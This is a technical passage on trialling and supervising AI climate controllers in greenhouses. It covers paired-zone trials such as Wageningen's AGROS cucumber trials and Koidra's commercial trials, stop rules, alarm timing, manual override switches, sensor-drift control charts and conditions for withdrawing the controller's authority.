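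According to Gamble and Gao, the idea of direct control came from the operators, who found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. The new system chose settings every five minutes and discarded any action it had low confidence in. Software at the data centre then checked each command against its own limits. Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the plant would return smoothly to its ordinary rules. The energy needed for each unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level when direct control began and around 30% below nine months later.

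These percentages can't show whether the AI saved more by acting than by advising, because the two accounts appear to use different baselines. The company had also narrowed the range of settings for direct control. Gamble and Gao don't say what the system had to achieve before Google let it act, how long it was tested or how often it failed. The case is a good precedent for the order of the steps and the safeguards, but it provides no thresholds.

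Some suppliers cite Google's data centres as proof that reinforcement learning works in industry, though it is disputed whether the algorithm used there is reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count the data centres as a confirmed case without a public primary source that establishes it. Luo and colleagues, many of them from Google and DeepMind, describe the data-centre algorithm as similar to their own, which they call reinforcement learning.

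### How strict the gate should be

The operators' complaint at Google is also the best argument against a strict gate, which can keep a controller limited to giving advice for years. Advice arrives when the grower is busy, people carry it out late or in part, and after a few weeks they may approve it without reading it.

Requiring a controller to pass every criterion can also exclude good controllers. If a good controller has a 90% chance of passing each of eight independent criteria, it will pass all eight only 43% of the time.

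CISA and its partner agencies advise operators to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before anyone notices. Their guidance is for critical infrastructure such as dams and water treatment plants, where a mistake can kill people, so it is a poor guide to watering one compartment of tomatoes. It is more relevant when the controller runs a boiler or releases CO₂ where people work. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026) proposes gates for AI systems that analyse satellite images during disasters. It concludes that none of these systems has formally passed even the first gate, and that the evidence supports using them only as assistants.

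Vakhnovskyi is much more permissive and moves operators up through the levels over weeks. But he reports that sites that went straight to automatic control had more staff resistance and more manual overrides. He gives no figures, and those sites may have differed in other ways, but his report suggests that skipping the early stages saves less time than it seems to.

Much of this disagreement arises because the cost of a mistake varies. Suppose that, per square metre, letting the controller act earns €2 more per crop than taking its advice, and a failed crop loses €60. Letting it act pays only if fewer than one crop in 30 fails, and showing that with 95% confidence would take 89 crops in a row without a failure. If tight limits and a good fallback keep the worst loss to €6, letting it act pays as long as fewer than one crop in three fails, which takes only eight crops without a failure to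 show with the same confidence.

A farm can therefore apply less demanding criteria to a small increase in the controller's authority. It should still require the fault drills and the takeover test, which take days rather than seasons and support the claim that losses will stay small. It can wait to require a long track record until someone proposes widening the limits.

Human approval is a useful safeguard only if the grower catches bad recommendations. If the grower catches only 10 of 40 planted errors, approval stops about a quarter of the bad advice. Keeping the controller in recommendation mode then adds work and delay for little protection, and the filter may already provide most of that protection. The farm could send the grower fewer proposals, so that there is time to read them, or return the controller to shadow mode. For a low-risk action that has met the other criteria, letting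 the controller act within narrow limits may be safer, with the grower checking the plants instead of reviewing proposals.

Every gate should also have a decision date. If no one has approved the controller, rejected it or granted its one extension by then, it goes back to shadow mode, and the grower stops spending time on its advice.

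## First live trials beside a grower-run zone

The controller in the example tomato zone has now qualified to set the irrigation on dull days. A live trial can show how this affects the crop, but only if the grower keeps running a second zone as usual. Without that zone, nobody can tell whether a poor crop was due to the controller or to a bad spring. Research stations and commercial greenhouses have run several such comparisons, nearly always with a single zone for each method.

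### Matching the two zones

Both zones should hold the same variety, from the same batch of young plants, planted on the same day. Staff should prune, feed and pick the two crops in the same way unless those decisions are part of the test.

The zones will still differ. One may have an outside wall, a leaky vent or more shade from the building next door. Suppose zone A always yields 4% more than zone B, whoever runs it. A controller that is exactly as good as the grower will look 4% better if it runs zone A. If the controller and the grower swap zones for the next crop, it will look 4% worse, and the average of the two results is correct:

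$$D_1 = \tau + (A-B), \qquad D_2 = \tau - (A-B), \qquad \frac{D_1+D_2}{2} = \tau$$

Here D is the measured difference in each crop, A − B is the lasting difference between the zones, and τ is the controller's true effect.

Swapping doesn't remove one-off differences, such as mildew in one zone, and it takes many crops to average these out. If harvests from identical compartments have a standard deviation of 5%, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of about 7%. If four paired crops then showed an average difference of zero, they would rule out a loss of more than about 8% with 95% confidence, but not a smaller one.

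Irrigation is much easier to replicate than heating, which needs a whole compartment because the air mixes. The farm can divide one greenhouse into eight sections, each with its own valve, and pick four at random for the controller. All eight share the same air and nearly the same light. If the sections vary as much as the compartments do, one crop will provide about as much information as four crops in paired compartments.

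It also helps to run both zones on the grower's settings for the first few weeks, because any difference that appears in that time can't come from the controller.

A controller that acts only on dull days will have little effect on the harvest, so the water left in the pots at sunset is again the better main measure for this first trial.

### Agreeing on the measure

As with the exit criteria, the farm and the supplier should agree on the measure in advance. Before planting, they should write down the formula for comparing the zones, the prices it uses, the first and last days that count, and what they will do if a planting date slips.

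The formula should include costs, since a controller can increase the harvest by using more gas. The people who grade the fruit shouldn't know which zone it came from.

The dwarf tomato contest at Bleiswijk is a good model in these respects. Maree and colleagues set a formula for net profit and applied it to 50 plants from the centre of each compartment, leaving out the side rows. All commands went through one data platform, which let the organisers check that no team was controlling its greenhouse by hand. A farm should likewise log every manual change in the AI zone, because a grower's unrecorded corrections can make the controller look better than it is. The contest had no grower-run zone, as the reference team also used an algorithm.

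### Stop rules and a capped loss

A stop rule sets in advance the conditions for pausing or ending the trial. People find it hard to stop a project halfway through a crop, especially when the supplier's engineer has a plausible explanation for each bad week. The figures in the table are illustrative.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A severe error reaches the equipment, or the action filter or fallback fails | End the trial |
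| Pots hold at least 40 mL less than the grower's at sunset, two days running | Pause and inspect |
| Water, gas or electricity use is 25% above the grower's zone over a week | Pause and find the cause |
| The estimated loss reaches €6 per square metre | End the trial |

The rule on money is the hardest to apply because losses appear in the harvest weeks after they occur. Suppose the tomatoes are worth €3 per square metre each week, and a fault in the AI zone reduces new fruit by a fifth, a loss of 60 cents a week. The harvest doesn't drop until seven weeks later, when the zone has already lost €4.20 of fruit that would have ripened over the next seven weeks. To keep the total loss to €6, the grower has to stop the trial when the harvest has fallen short by only €1.80, three weeks after it first drops. Weekly counts of new fruit clusters would give an earlier warning.

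All of these rules depend on someone noticing a problem, but the size of the zone limits the loss even if nobody does. If a failed crop costs €60 per square metre, a 100-square-metre zone can't lose more than €6,000, provided that a fault there can't spread. If the zone shares a boiler or a water tank with the rest of the greenhouse, a fault can spread, so the farm would have to limit how much heat or water the zone can draw.

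If the trial ends early, the results should still include the crop, however unusual, because it provides the evidence the farm most needs. The farm and the supplier should also agree before the trial on who pays for any lost fruit.

### Wageningen's cucumber trial

Wageningen's AGROS cucumber trial is one of the best-documented comparisons of automated control with a grower-run zone. Staff planted the same variety in three identical 96 m² compartments on 11 January 2023 and picked the last fruit on 11 May. Experienced growers and advisers ran one compartment, a digital twin ran another, and a reinforcement learning policy ran the third.

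All three aimed for the highest net profit, defined as the value of the fruit minus the cost of heating, electricity and CO₂. Dieleman, Elings and colleagues list the prices, which were the same for every compartment, in *Autonomous greenhouse climate and crop control in high wire cucumber*. A top-grade cucumber was worth €0.65, and electricity cost €0.40 per kilowatt-hour at peak times and €0.30 at others. These prices were high because the team set them during the energy crisis of late 2022.

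The trial's other main measure was light use efficiency, the weight of fruit harvested per unit of light the crop received.

| | Growers | Digital twin | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light use efficiency | 24.5 g/mol | 20.1 g/mol | 22.2 g/mol |
| Net profit | Highest | Lowest | In between |
| Lamps at peak prices | Mostly on | Half power for many hours | Similar to the growers |
| Daily average temperature | Close to the plan for that day's light | Varied widely around it | Varied widely around it |

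The growers spent the most but still made the most profit because their crop produced more. They harvested 119.5 cucumbers per square metre, mainly because they left more fruit on the plants in the last five or six weeks. This was 27% more than the 94 predicted in the cultivation plan, although Dieleman and colleagues say in their summary that the harvest closely matched the plan. The comparison zone is also useful because a controller that produced 100 cucumbers per square metre would have beaten the plan by 6% but fallen 16% short of the growers.

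The digital twin spent less because it used a lower estimate of how much fruit the crop would produce from lamp light. One mole of lamp light cost 4.4 cents at peak prices. The growers expected it to produce 25 g of fruit, worth 4.3 cents, so peak lighting almost paid for itself, and they kept the lamps on for stability. The twin's estimate was 21 g, worth 3.6 cents, so it dimmed the lamps. Each crop then performed roughly in line with the estimate used to control it. The twin's estimate may have been right for its own crop, or its choices may have made the crop less productive.

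Dieleman and colleagues suggest that the larger day-to-day swings in temperature and light may have lowered efficiency in both automated compartments, but they say the cause is hard to identify. Pruning is another possible cause, because the learned policy didn't control pruning or irrigation, and a preset pruning plan limited its harvest. The policy received information about the weather and the greenhouse climate, but none about the crop itself. It copied the growers for the first three weeks, so the trial did not test it on newly planted cucumbers.

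Chance may also explain part of the gap, since each method had only one compartment. If compartments vary by 5%, two run the same way would differ by as much as the growers' and the learned policy's did about one time in five. Variation of that size is unlikely to explain the twin's 18% gap, but a lasting fault in the compartment or conditions particular to that season still could.

The trial gives no reason to expect an automated compartment to outperform a skilled team. The team was probably better than most, so the result might have been different against an average grower.

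The trial provides less evidence about safety. Both automated crops survived four months and produced well, and the wider temperature swings caused no obvious damage. But one crop without a failure rules out only failure rates above 95%, by the same formula as before. People also measured the plants by hand and entered the drainage data, so that a sensor failure wouldn't disrupt crop decisions. Dieleman and colleagues don't say how often anyone had to correct a controller or what limits it worked within. Their finding that autonomous control is feasible seems fair for a closely watched research greenhouse, but three compartments are too few to support the talk's conclusion that it is "ready to be used".

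### Three trials at Great Lakes Greenhouses

In each trial at Great Lakes Greenhouses, a commercial site, the AI ran one zone and the farm's growers ran another. Koidra, which supplied the AI, wrote the report on the trials.

| Trial | Crop and dates | Growers' yield | AI yield | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eggplant, 19 April to 25 October 2022 | 17.06 kg/m² | 21.93 kg/m² | +28.5% |
| 2 | Mini cucumber, 18 July to 18 October 2022 | 13.7 kg/m² | 15.9 kg/m² | +16.1% |
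| 3 | Mini cucumber; growers 17 October to 16 December 2024, AI 8 November 2024 to 9 January 2025 | 8.69 kg/m² | 7.55 kg/m² | −13% |

The first two trials had matched planting dates, and the growers set the same lighting in both zones. The 28.5% gain in the first trial is far larger than the differences that normally arise between compartments by chance. But the controller in that trial was a set of rules written with expert growers, so the result isn't evidence for reinforcement learning, which Koidra introduced in the second trial. Great Lakes is mainly a cucumber grower, and its staff may have had less experience with eggplant. If so, the trial may mostly show the value of good rules to growers who are new to a crop.

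The reported gain in the second trial varies by source. Tran reports 16.1%. Snook (2023), in *Driving autonomous greenhouse growth*, quotes the company's founder as saying 19%, and HortiDaily's *Streamlining data to boost energy efficiency and yield* gives 19.6%. None explains the difference. The higher figures might come from a different end date or way of counting the harvest, choices that a formula agreed beforehand would settle.

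In the third trial, the AI also controlled the lamps for the first time. Lighting can take over 90% of the power in a fully lit greenhouse, so this was the first test of how the AI used most of the electricity. But Great Lakes planted the AI zone three weeks after the growers' zone, for business reasons. The AI's cucumbers grew into the darkest part of winter, and their yield was 13% lower.

### The dispute over the third trial

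Ontario's electricity system operator, IESO, helped fund the work through a programme for saving energy and supporting the grid. IESO's project brief, *Energy Efficient Autonomous Greenhouse*, lists a measurement-and-verification (M&V) report among the planned outputs. That report does not seem to be public, so the supplier's rebuttal is the only source for the evaluators' case.

According to Tran, the evaluators compared the yield with the electricity used by the lamps. She objects that this ignores sunlight, and the growers' zone received more than twice as much of it. She prefers light use efficiency, which counts both sources and reverses the result. The middle row of the table is calculated from her figures, using lamp light in place of electricity.

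| Measure | Growers' zone | AI zone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 8.69 kg/m² | 7.55 kg/m² | −13% |
| Yield per mole of lamp light | 26.8 g | 22.3 g | −17% |
| Yield per mole of all light | 10.2 g | 13.2 g | +29% |

Tran is right that a measure ignoring sunlight will penalise whichever zone grows later in the autumn. But her preferred measure can err in the opposite direction, because it assumes that every mole of light is equally useful to the crop.

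The growers' zone received 279 more moles per square metre and yielded 1,140 g more fruit. If the extra light was worth

$$\frac{1140}{279} \approx 4.1\ \text{g/mol}$$

then the difference in light explains the whole difference in yield, and the AI was no better than the growers. If it was worth 7 g/mol, the AI's advantage was about 12%. The reported 29% requires the extra light to have been as productive as the average, at about 10 g/mol.

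The growers' extra sunlight was probably less productive. The two crops overlapped from 8 November to 16 December, when both zones should have received about the same sunlight, so the extra came in the first 22 days after planting, when young plants have few leaves to catch it. At Bleiswijk, cucumbers took four weeks to produce their first fruit. Early light still helps to build the leaves that feed later fruit. The AI may well have done better than the growers, but these figures can't show by how much.

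The heating result has a similar problem. During the overlap, the AI zone used 21% less heating energy while staying slightly warmer, at 21.8 °C compared with 21.6 °C. The evaluators accepted the figure but doubted the comparison, because the crops were at different stages. The growers' plants were three weeks older, and larger plants release more water vapour, which growers often remove by opening the vents and heating the air that replaces it. The similar temperatures therefore don't settle the matter, although Tran replies that they do. The AI zone's vents were open slightly less, which could reflect better control, smaller plants or both.

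Tran also complains that the evaluators ignored the first two trials, in which the zones had the same planting dates. This objection is reasonable if the question is whether the AI can grow more fruit, but weaker for a programme concerned with electricity, because the AI didn't control the lamps in either trial. The evaluators also suggested that neither the growers nor the AI had made full use of the lighting. Tran answers that the lamps in both zones already ran for about 19 hours a day and were too weak to do much more.

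Her report contains several inconsistencies of its own:

- The improvement in yield per unit of light is 31.9% in the list of results and 29.4% in the detailed analysis.
- The heating saving is 24.7% in the list and 21.1% in the analysis.
- The AI crop started 24 days late according to the text, but the planting dates are 22 days apart. (The end dates are 24 days apart.)
- The AI zone received 54% of the growers' light according to the text, but the table of measurements gives 67%.

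None of these alters the direction of a result, but in the first two cases the larger figure appears in the headline results, where most readers will see it.

Tran advises future projects to agree on the measures while designing the trial, and to agree on them again before it ends if the design changes. Dunsky's *Evaluation of the Grid Innovation Fund (GIF)* (2025), an outside review of five other projects with the same funder, similarly recommends planning the evaluation at the design stage, with defined baselines and seasonal adjustments. At Great Lakes, planting both zones on the same day would have avoided most of the argument.

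The safety evidence from the three trials is thin but mildly encouraging. The AI ran two summer crops and a winter crop without any reported crop loss. Less ventilation in winter could have made the air damp enough to encourage disease, but the team saw no outbreak that it could attribute to humidity. Snook reports that growers could switch back to manual control at any time. Nobody has published how often they did, or how often the safety constraints changed a command.

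### A university test of the same supplier's system

The closest thing to an independent check on Koidra's system is an Ohio State University trial, although the company's founder is a co-author of the paper. *Comparison of AI-driven and Conventional Climate Control Strategies for Greenhouse Tomato Production* (Kim, Kubota and colleagues, 2025) describes growing tomatoes for 145 days in two identical 482 m² compartments, one run by the AI and one by people.

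| Per square metre | Grower | AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 8.5 kg | 9.3 kg | +9% |
| Gas for heating | 79 MJ | 190 MJ | +141% |
| Electricity for lamps | 80.4 kWh | 91.4 kWh | +14% |
| Irrigation | 785 L | 936 L | +19% |
| Fertiliser | 639 g | 878 g | +37% |

The AI kept the greenhouse warmer, with hot pipes and closed windows. It produced 0.8 kg more tomatoes but used about 42 kWh more energy, with gas converted to kilowatt-hours. That is about 52 kWh per extra kilogram, while the grower's crop took about 12 kWh per kilogram on average. Whether the extra yield was worth the energy depends on the prices of gas, power and tomatoes.

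HortiDaily's *AI outperforms conventional cherry tomato growing by 9.6%*, which presents Koidra's account of the trial, reports the gain in yield but not the extra gas, electricity and water used. It also says the compartments followed identical maintenance protocols, but Kim and colleagues report that staff pruned leaves in the AI compartment by a different rule, based on how much light reached the bottom of the canopy. The AI's plants kept more leaves, which may explain some of the extra fruit and some of the extra water use.

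The most relevant result for safety is that the compartment used 2.4 times as much gas as its neighbour over the trial, apparently without harming the crop. A rule based only on the condition of the plants would never have stopped this, but a weekly limit on energy use relative to the other zone should have flagged it early on.

### Other commercial trials

Koidra also tested its system on eggplant at DC Farms in Ontario. HortiDaily's *A 5% increase in production during the trial period* (2025) describes the first trial there. Dao, who works for Koidra, reports in *Measuring improvements in smart growing across 2025* that in a second trial, from May to November 2025, the AI zone yielded 6.8% more than the reference zone. These gains are much smaller than the first gains at Great Lakes and may be closer to what an experienced eggplant grower could expect. They are also small enough that a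 lasting difference between the zones could explain them, which could be checked by switching which zone the AI controls.

Dao also reports a 12% improvement in energy efficiency. This figure combines 18 weeks of harvest with five weeks of steam measurements, taken from 21 October to 24 November. The steam saving in those five weeks was under 5%, and the summer saving is unknown. Dao acknowledges the mismatch and describes the result as a relative trend.

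From September, the AI controlled irrigation in both zones. The farm may have had good reason, since drainage stayed closer to its target under AI control. But from then on, the trial could compare the AI with the growers only on decisions other than irrigation. A farm that wants a clean result has to keep improvements out of the comparison zone until the trial ends, unless the losses from withholding them reach the limit in a stop rule.

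An earlier Dutch trial was closer to an autopilot working within set limits. Vegetable Growers News' *Rijk Zwaan completes autonomous growing trial* (2022) describes two departments that started growing cucumbers for seed at the same time in the second half of 2021. The grower reviewed the strategy every week, and in one department, software from Blue Radix carried it out by controlling the heating and vents. Blue Radix staff checked that the settings stayed within the grower's framework and called the grower about large deviations. The grower found the automated department steadier than the manual one. The article supports the claim that the software followed instructions, but it gives no yields, costs or counts of deviations, so it doesn't show that the crop benefited.

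### The second AGROS trial

Wageningen ran another three-compartment cucumber trial from January to May 2026. Wageningen University & Research's *AGROS II takes autonomous growing to the next level* (2026), published as the trial began, describes the same goal, maximum net profit, for a digital twin, an AI algorithm and a group of growers. This time the growers judged the crop from sensor data on a dashboard before going into the greenhouse to check.

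The change helps show which sensors growers can rely on, but it means the 2026 trial can't simply repeat the 2023 comparison. If the gap between the growers and the twin has narrowed, the twin may have improved, or the dashboard may have made the growers' job harder.

According to Wageningen University & Research's *AGROS II*, the digital twin controlled the climate and water supply effectively, and production in the growers' compartment was in line with the plan. The project page gives no figures for yield or profit and no results for the AI algorithm. In the next trial, planned for 2027, the digital twin will support growers' daily decisions, and the growers will stay in control.

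## Supervising the autopilot and withdrawing its authority

During a trial, growers and engineers look at the AI zone every day. Once the controller runs the zone routinely, they turn to other work, and a fault can do damage for longer before anyone notices.

*Shadow operator* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2023) describes a six-hour accident of this kind at a gas plant in Nanjing, China, which separates air into oxygen, nitrogen and argon and supplies a steelworks. A model predictive controller handled changes in output while operators supervised. One of the controller's main inputs, an argon measurement, read about 2.6% too low, and the controller responded by pushing the plant towards a blockage. The operators didn't recognise its behaviour as abnormal and switched it off only when an alarm sounded. They then corrected the plant by hand, but so slowly that it passed a second, more serious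 limit.

### What to monitor

| Monitor | Signs of trouble | How soon they appear |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Old, stuck or drifting readings; two sensors that disagree | Minutes to weeks |
| Proposals | Sudden swings; a setting that stays at its limit | Minutes to days |
| Filter interventions | A rising rate, or a sudden drop to zero, which may mean the filter has stopped | Days to weeks |
| Crop response | Pot weight, drainage or weekly growth outside the usual range | Hours to weeks |

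The autopilot's inputs deserve the most attention. Vakhnovskyi reports that control worsened across his company's sites mainly because of sensor drift, not the control algorithm.

A temperature sensor can be wrong even when its record is steady. If it reads 1 °C too low and the target is 18 °C, the controller heats the air to 19 °C while the log shows 18 °C all night. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin Under Sensor Drift* (2026) cites research on heating and ventilation systems in which the control loop masked such a fault or shifted its symptoms elsewhere. In the greenhouse, the symptom would be higher fuel use. When it is 4 °C outside, the extra degree takes about 7% more heat, so plotting heating energy against outdoor temperature can help reveal the fault.

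### Ranking alarms by time to harm

Siemens' *Alarm Management* (2010) quotes the industrial standard ISA-18.2, which defines an alarm as a signal of a malfunction or abnormal condition that requires a response. A message that needs no response belongs in a daily report. Rockwell Automation's *Alarm Rationalization and Implementation* tells engineers to work out what would happen if the operator did nothing, and how long the operator needs to respond, before they assign an alarm a priority. The times below are illustrative.

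| Condition | Time to harm | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| Vents stay shut on a clear day | About an hour | Siren and phone call |
| Heating fails on a freezing night | One to two hours | Phone call, then a second person |
| No water reaches the pots on a hot day | A few hours | Phone call |
| Strong heat continues into a second day | One or two more days, for tomato pollen | Message that someone must answer that day |
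| Two moisture probes slowly diverge | Days to weeks | Daily report |

The vent alarm has to stay on all year, because greenhouses can reach damaging temperatures on clear days even in winter, according to Alabama Extension (2022).

One fault can also set off dozens of alarms. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example of an alarm flood an operator can't manage. In a power cut, every pump, fan and sensor might report a failure, so the software should combine these alarms into one message that the power is off.

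False alarms lead people to ignore real ones. Greenhouse Grower's *Five Things To Consider Before Purchasing A Greenhouse Alarm* recommends placing the temperature sensor near the top of the crop, in a ventilated shield that blocks direct sun.

### Can anyone get there in time?

Supervision is adequate only if a person can fix the problem before it harms the crop:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{reach}} + t_{\text{correct}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

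The second term is travel time, or login time if the person can fix the problem remotely. Control Global's *Alarm management is more than just rationalization* recommends a similar comparison for each alarm in a factory, using the longest time an operator might take.

Suppose the boiler in the example tomato zone stops at two in the morning. The air is at 16.5 °C, it is −5 °C outside, and the energy screen is open. The difference between inside and outside shrinks exponentially with a time constant of two hours, so after t hours the air temperature is

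$$T(t) = -5 + 21.5\,e^{-t/2}$$

The greenhouse loses about 8.5 °C in the first hour. This is fast but plausible, since Greenhouse Grower cites a drop of 15 °F (8.3 °C) within an hour in a high tunnel, a simple plastic greenhouse. If the grower wants to stop the fall before 5 °C, the time to harm is

$$t_{\text{harm}} = 2\ln\frac{21.5}{10} \approx 1.53\ \text{hours, or 92 minutes}$$

| Step | Alarm at 14 °C | Alarm at 10 °C |
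|---|---|---|
| Air cools to the alarm temperature | 15 min | 43 min |
| System confirms the reading and wakes the grower | 10 min | 10 min |
| Grower drives to the site | 25 min | 25 min |
| Grower finds the fault and starts a backup heater | 20 min | 20 min |
| Heater stops the fall | 15 min | 15 min |
| Total | 85 min | 113 min |

An alarm at 10 °C comes too late. An alarm at 14 °C leaves seven minutes to spare, which the grower could lose by sleeping through the first call. An alarm on the burner itself could detect the fault in two minutes and cut the total to 72 minutes. Closing the screen would help more, because in Körner's simple model it halves the heat loss, which would double the time to harm to about three hours.

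At −15 °C outside, with the screen open, the time to harm is 55 minutes. Nobody who lives 25 minutes away can respond in time, so either the backup heater has to start automatically or someone has to sleep on site.

The action filter can't help with a broken boiler, because it only limits commands. A bad heating setpoint from the controller is less urgent, since the filter keeps it within 2 °C of the plan and the grower can log in from home to correct it.

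### An experiment on noticing wrong decisions

The calculation assumes that an alarm detects the fault. If a person has to notice that the controller is behaving oddly, detection time is longer and varies more.

After the Nanjing accident, Yang, Shao and colleagues built training software, which they called a "shadow operator" in their paper's title. It is unrelated to shadow mode. They chose two novices of similar skill from a group of five and randomly assigned one to train with the software and the other to train with the plant's chief operator. After 27 practice examinations, each novice supervised automatic control through three changes in oxygen output on a simulator. In each task, the automatic control made wrong decisions at a set time, and the novice had to notice, take over and finish the task by hand.

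The shortest gap between a wrong decision and a takeover was 114 seconds. The researchers attribute the delay to the plant, where a wrong action takes time to have a visible effect. The controller acts every 30 seconds, so it could make three more decisions in that time. The novice who trained with the software took over sooner and scored higher, but only one person trained with each method, so the difference may come from the people and not the training.

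The 114-second result is a poor guide to how long detection usually takes because it is the best of only six takeovers by two people. Both operators had instructions to catch errors, and their tasks took minutes rather than a whole night. A greenhouse also responds more slowly. A wrong temperature may not be noticeable for half an hour, and a missed watering may not be noticeable for half a day. Where harm can occur quickly, the farm should rely on automatic alarms rather than on someone spotting strange behaviour on a screen.

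### Loss of attention and skill

A better controller can make its supervisor worse at handling failures. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) reports that as automation increases, routine performance improves, but people become much worse at monitoring and at reacting when something fails. *When Context Dominates* (2026), a study of drivers, adds that taking back control happens over time, and that people who have been less engaged respond more slowly and less effectively.

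Some of the best current evidence on lost skill comes from medicine, and it is mixed. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a study of doctors who had routinely used AI to find growths in the bowel. They found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of those they later did without it. Sánchez treats this as a signal rather than proof, because a before-and-after comparison can't exclude other causes.

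Pedersen, Mori and colleagues found no such loss in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (2026). They followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after the use of AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before using AI and 27.2% after. The uncertainty range includes a fall to about 23%, so a moderate loss of skill remains possible.

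Those doctors still did every examination themselves. A grower whose controller sets the irrigation may stop making that decision altogether, and so could well lose more skill than they did. The grower can stay in practice by continuing to write a plan, perhaps once a fortnight, before seeing the controller's.

Takeover drills also need repeating. In *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (Chiou, Talha and Stolkin, 2023), 20 people steered a simulated rescue robot, switching between manual and automatic control. All had passed a training course first, but they were still improving after five trials. A farm should therefore train each person until they meet a standard, such as three correct takeovers in a row, rather than for a fixed number of hours. The drills could include wrong targets from an outdated model, badly coordinated actions and false measurements, which are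 the three kinds of error that Yang, Shao and colleagues built into their software.

### The override switch and the log

The manual override should be a physical switch beside the climate computer that cuts off the controller and restores the grower's fixed settings. It has to work when the internet is down, the supplier's server has failed or the controller has crashed. An override that exists only in a phone app will fail in those cases.

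Alarms need the same independence. Greenhouse Grower ranks a landline first because it keeps working in a power cut. A mobile connection with a battery comes next. An internet alarm also needs a battery for the modem. A simple backup can be cheap. A grower writing for the American Rhododendron Society spent about a hundred dollars and a day's work on a thermostat and bell that warn of freezing.

Both people and software should be able to take authority away from the controller, but only a person should be able to give it back, as with a latched fallback.

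The log must be detailed enough for someone to reconstruct any action. Investigators in Nanjing could explain the accident because they had records of the false input, the blockage indicator, and whether a person or the controller was in charge at each moment. Besides what it already logs, a farm should record who or what controlled each setting, when someone answered each alarm, and every calibration, repair and software update.

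CISA advises recording the AI's actions under a separate identity so nobody confuses them with those of staff or other machines. The controller shouldn't be able to edit the log. A good monthly check is to pick one action at random and ask someone who wasn't there to explain it from the records alone.

### Detecting drift with a control chart

A control chart plots a measurement over time and signals when it leaves its normal range. Suppose the zone has a second temperature sensor beside the one the controller uses. The software records the difference d between their readings at the same hour each night. When both sensors work properly, d varies around zero with a standard deviation σ of 0.2 °C.

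The simplest chart signals when d is more than 3σ from zero, or 0.6 °C. According to *Average Run Length (ARL)*, from the statistics software maker SigmaXL, such a chart gives a false alarm about once in 370 readings. With daily readings, that is about once a year for one sensor and once every 18 days for twenty. Tightening the limit to 2σ would detect drift sooner, but twenty sensors would then give nearly one false alarm a day. More frequent readings would also increase false alarms, since 370 readings at five-minute intervals take only 31 hours.

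For slow drift, it works better to plot a running average that gives recent readings more weight:

$$z_t = \lambda d_t + (1-\lambda)z_{t-1}, \qquad \text{limits} = \pm 3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{2-\lambda}}$$

This is an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart. Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* explains that the chart responds faster to a shift because it uses all the earlier data. With λ = 0.2, random errors partly cancel and the limits narrow to 0.2 °C. If the sensor drifts by 0.02 °C a day, and we ignore random scatter, the average would cross its limit on day 14, when the sensor is off by 0.28 °C, an error too small to matter much to a tomato crop. Single readings would not cross their limit until day 30.

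The false-alarm rates assume that the readings are independent and follow a bell curve. In a simulation by SigmaXL, strongly skewed data made false alarms 1.4 times as frequent on an EWMA chart. The farm should therefore try its limits on a few months of good records first.

The chart needs a reference sensor because readings can change with conditions in the greenhouse as well as with sensor drift. Yang, Bohlin and Oechtering (2024), in *Environmental Variation or Instrumental Drift?*, found that ignoring real changes in the air when judging CO₂ sensors can lead to wrong calibration. Two sensors can show that one has drifted but not which one. A third usually identifies it, and the controller can then use the middle reading. Vakhnovskyi added a similar arrangement after the first year, when false alarms from drifting sensors had become the leading maintenance problem.

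### When to withdraw authority

CISA recommends setting thresholds for returning to non-AI control. The farm should write these down in advance, like the stop rules for a trial. A regression test (last column) is a short check that a change hasn't altered behaviour that worked before.

| Trigger | Immediate response | Before the controller acts again |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor drift | Fallback controller, then shadow mode | Recalibration and a regression test |
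| Filter changes 5 or more of the last 30 daily plans | Recommendation mode | Find the cause; full shadow test if the fix alters the controller |
| New season or unfamiliar weather | Recommendation mode if it has passed a shadow test there, otherwise shadow mode | The original gate, for those conditions |
| New crop or variety | Shadow mode | Full shadow test |
| Identical replacement part | Recommendation mode | Regression test and a check of the part |
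| New type of boiler, lamp, screen or sensor | Shadow mode | Full shadow test |
| Retrained model, new language model or new objective | New version in shadow mode | Full shadow test |
| Security patch or display change | Approved version keeps running | Regression test |

Recommendation mode suits a controller whose proposals are probably still sensible. If its inputs are wrong or its software is untested, shadow mode is better, because bad advice wastes the grower's time and may influence their decisions.

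The threshold of five interventions in 30 days is a compromise between false triggers and missed problems. If the filter normally changes 5% of plans, it would change five or more by chance in under 2% of 30-day periods. If the rate has risen to 20%, interventions would reach the threshold within 30 days about three times in four. Bad days tend to cluster, so false triggers will be somewhat more common than the 2% figure suggests, but limiting the autopilot to recommendations for a fortnight unnecessarily does little harm.

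### Full shadow test or regression test

A regression test is enough when the change shouldn't alter any proposal or how the equipment responds. Engineers rerun stored decisions through the changed software and compare its proposals with those of the approved version. Sixty days of records give thousands of cases, which a computer can usually process quickly. The engineers then repeat the fault drills and run the new version on live data for a few days to catch errors in units or file formats, like the one in the kidney trial.

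The controller needs a full shadow test if any proposal differs without a good explanation, or if an update is meant to improve its decisions. Language models are awkward to test by comparing proposals because, as CISA points out, their makers usually build in randomness, so the same input can produce different answers. Unless engineers can turn off the randomness, they can't realistically expect identical proposals, and a full test is safer.

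Yang, Shao and colleagues warn that a controller can coordinate its actions badly after maintenance if nobody has measured how a new valve behaves. Even when an irrigation valve is replaced with the same model, someone should catch the water from a few drippers to confirm that one shot is still 20 mL.

A full test can last a whole crop cycle, while a supplier may release an update every month. The farm can keep one approved version throughout each cycle, install security patches after a regression test, and save other updates for the next planting. The contract has to allow this. CISA advises buyers to negotiate control over when AI features are switched on or off, and says suppliers should disclose any sign that their AI can act wrongly.

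### When staff and the controller share a zone

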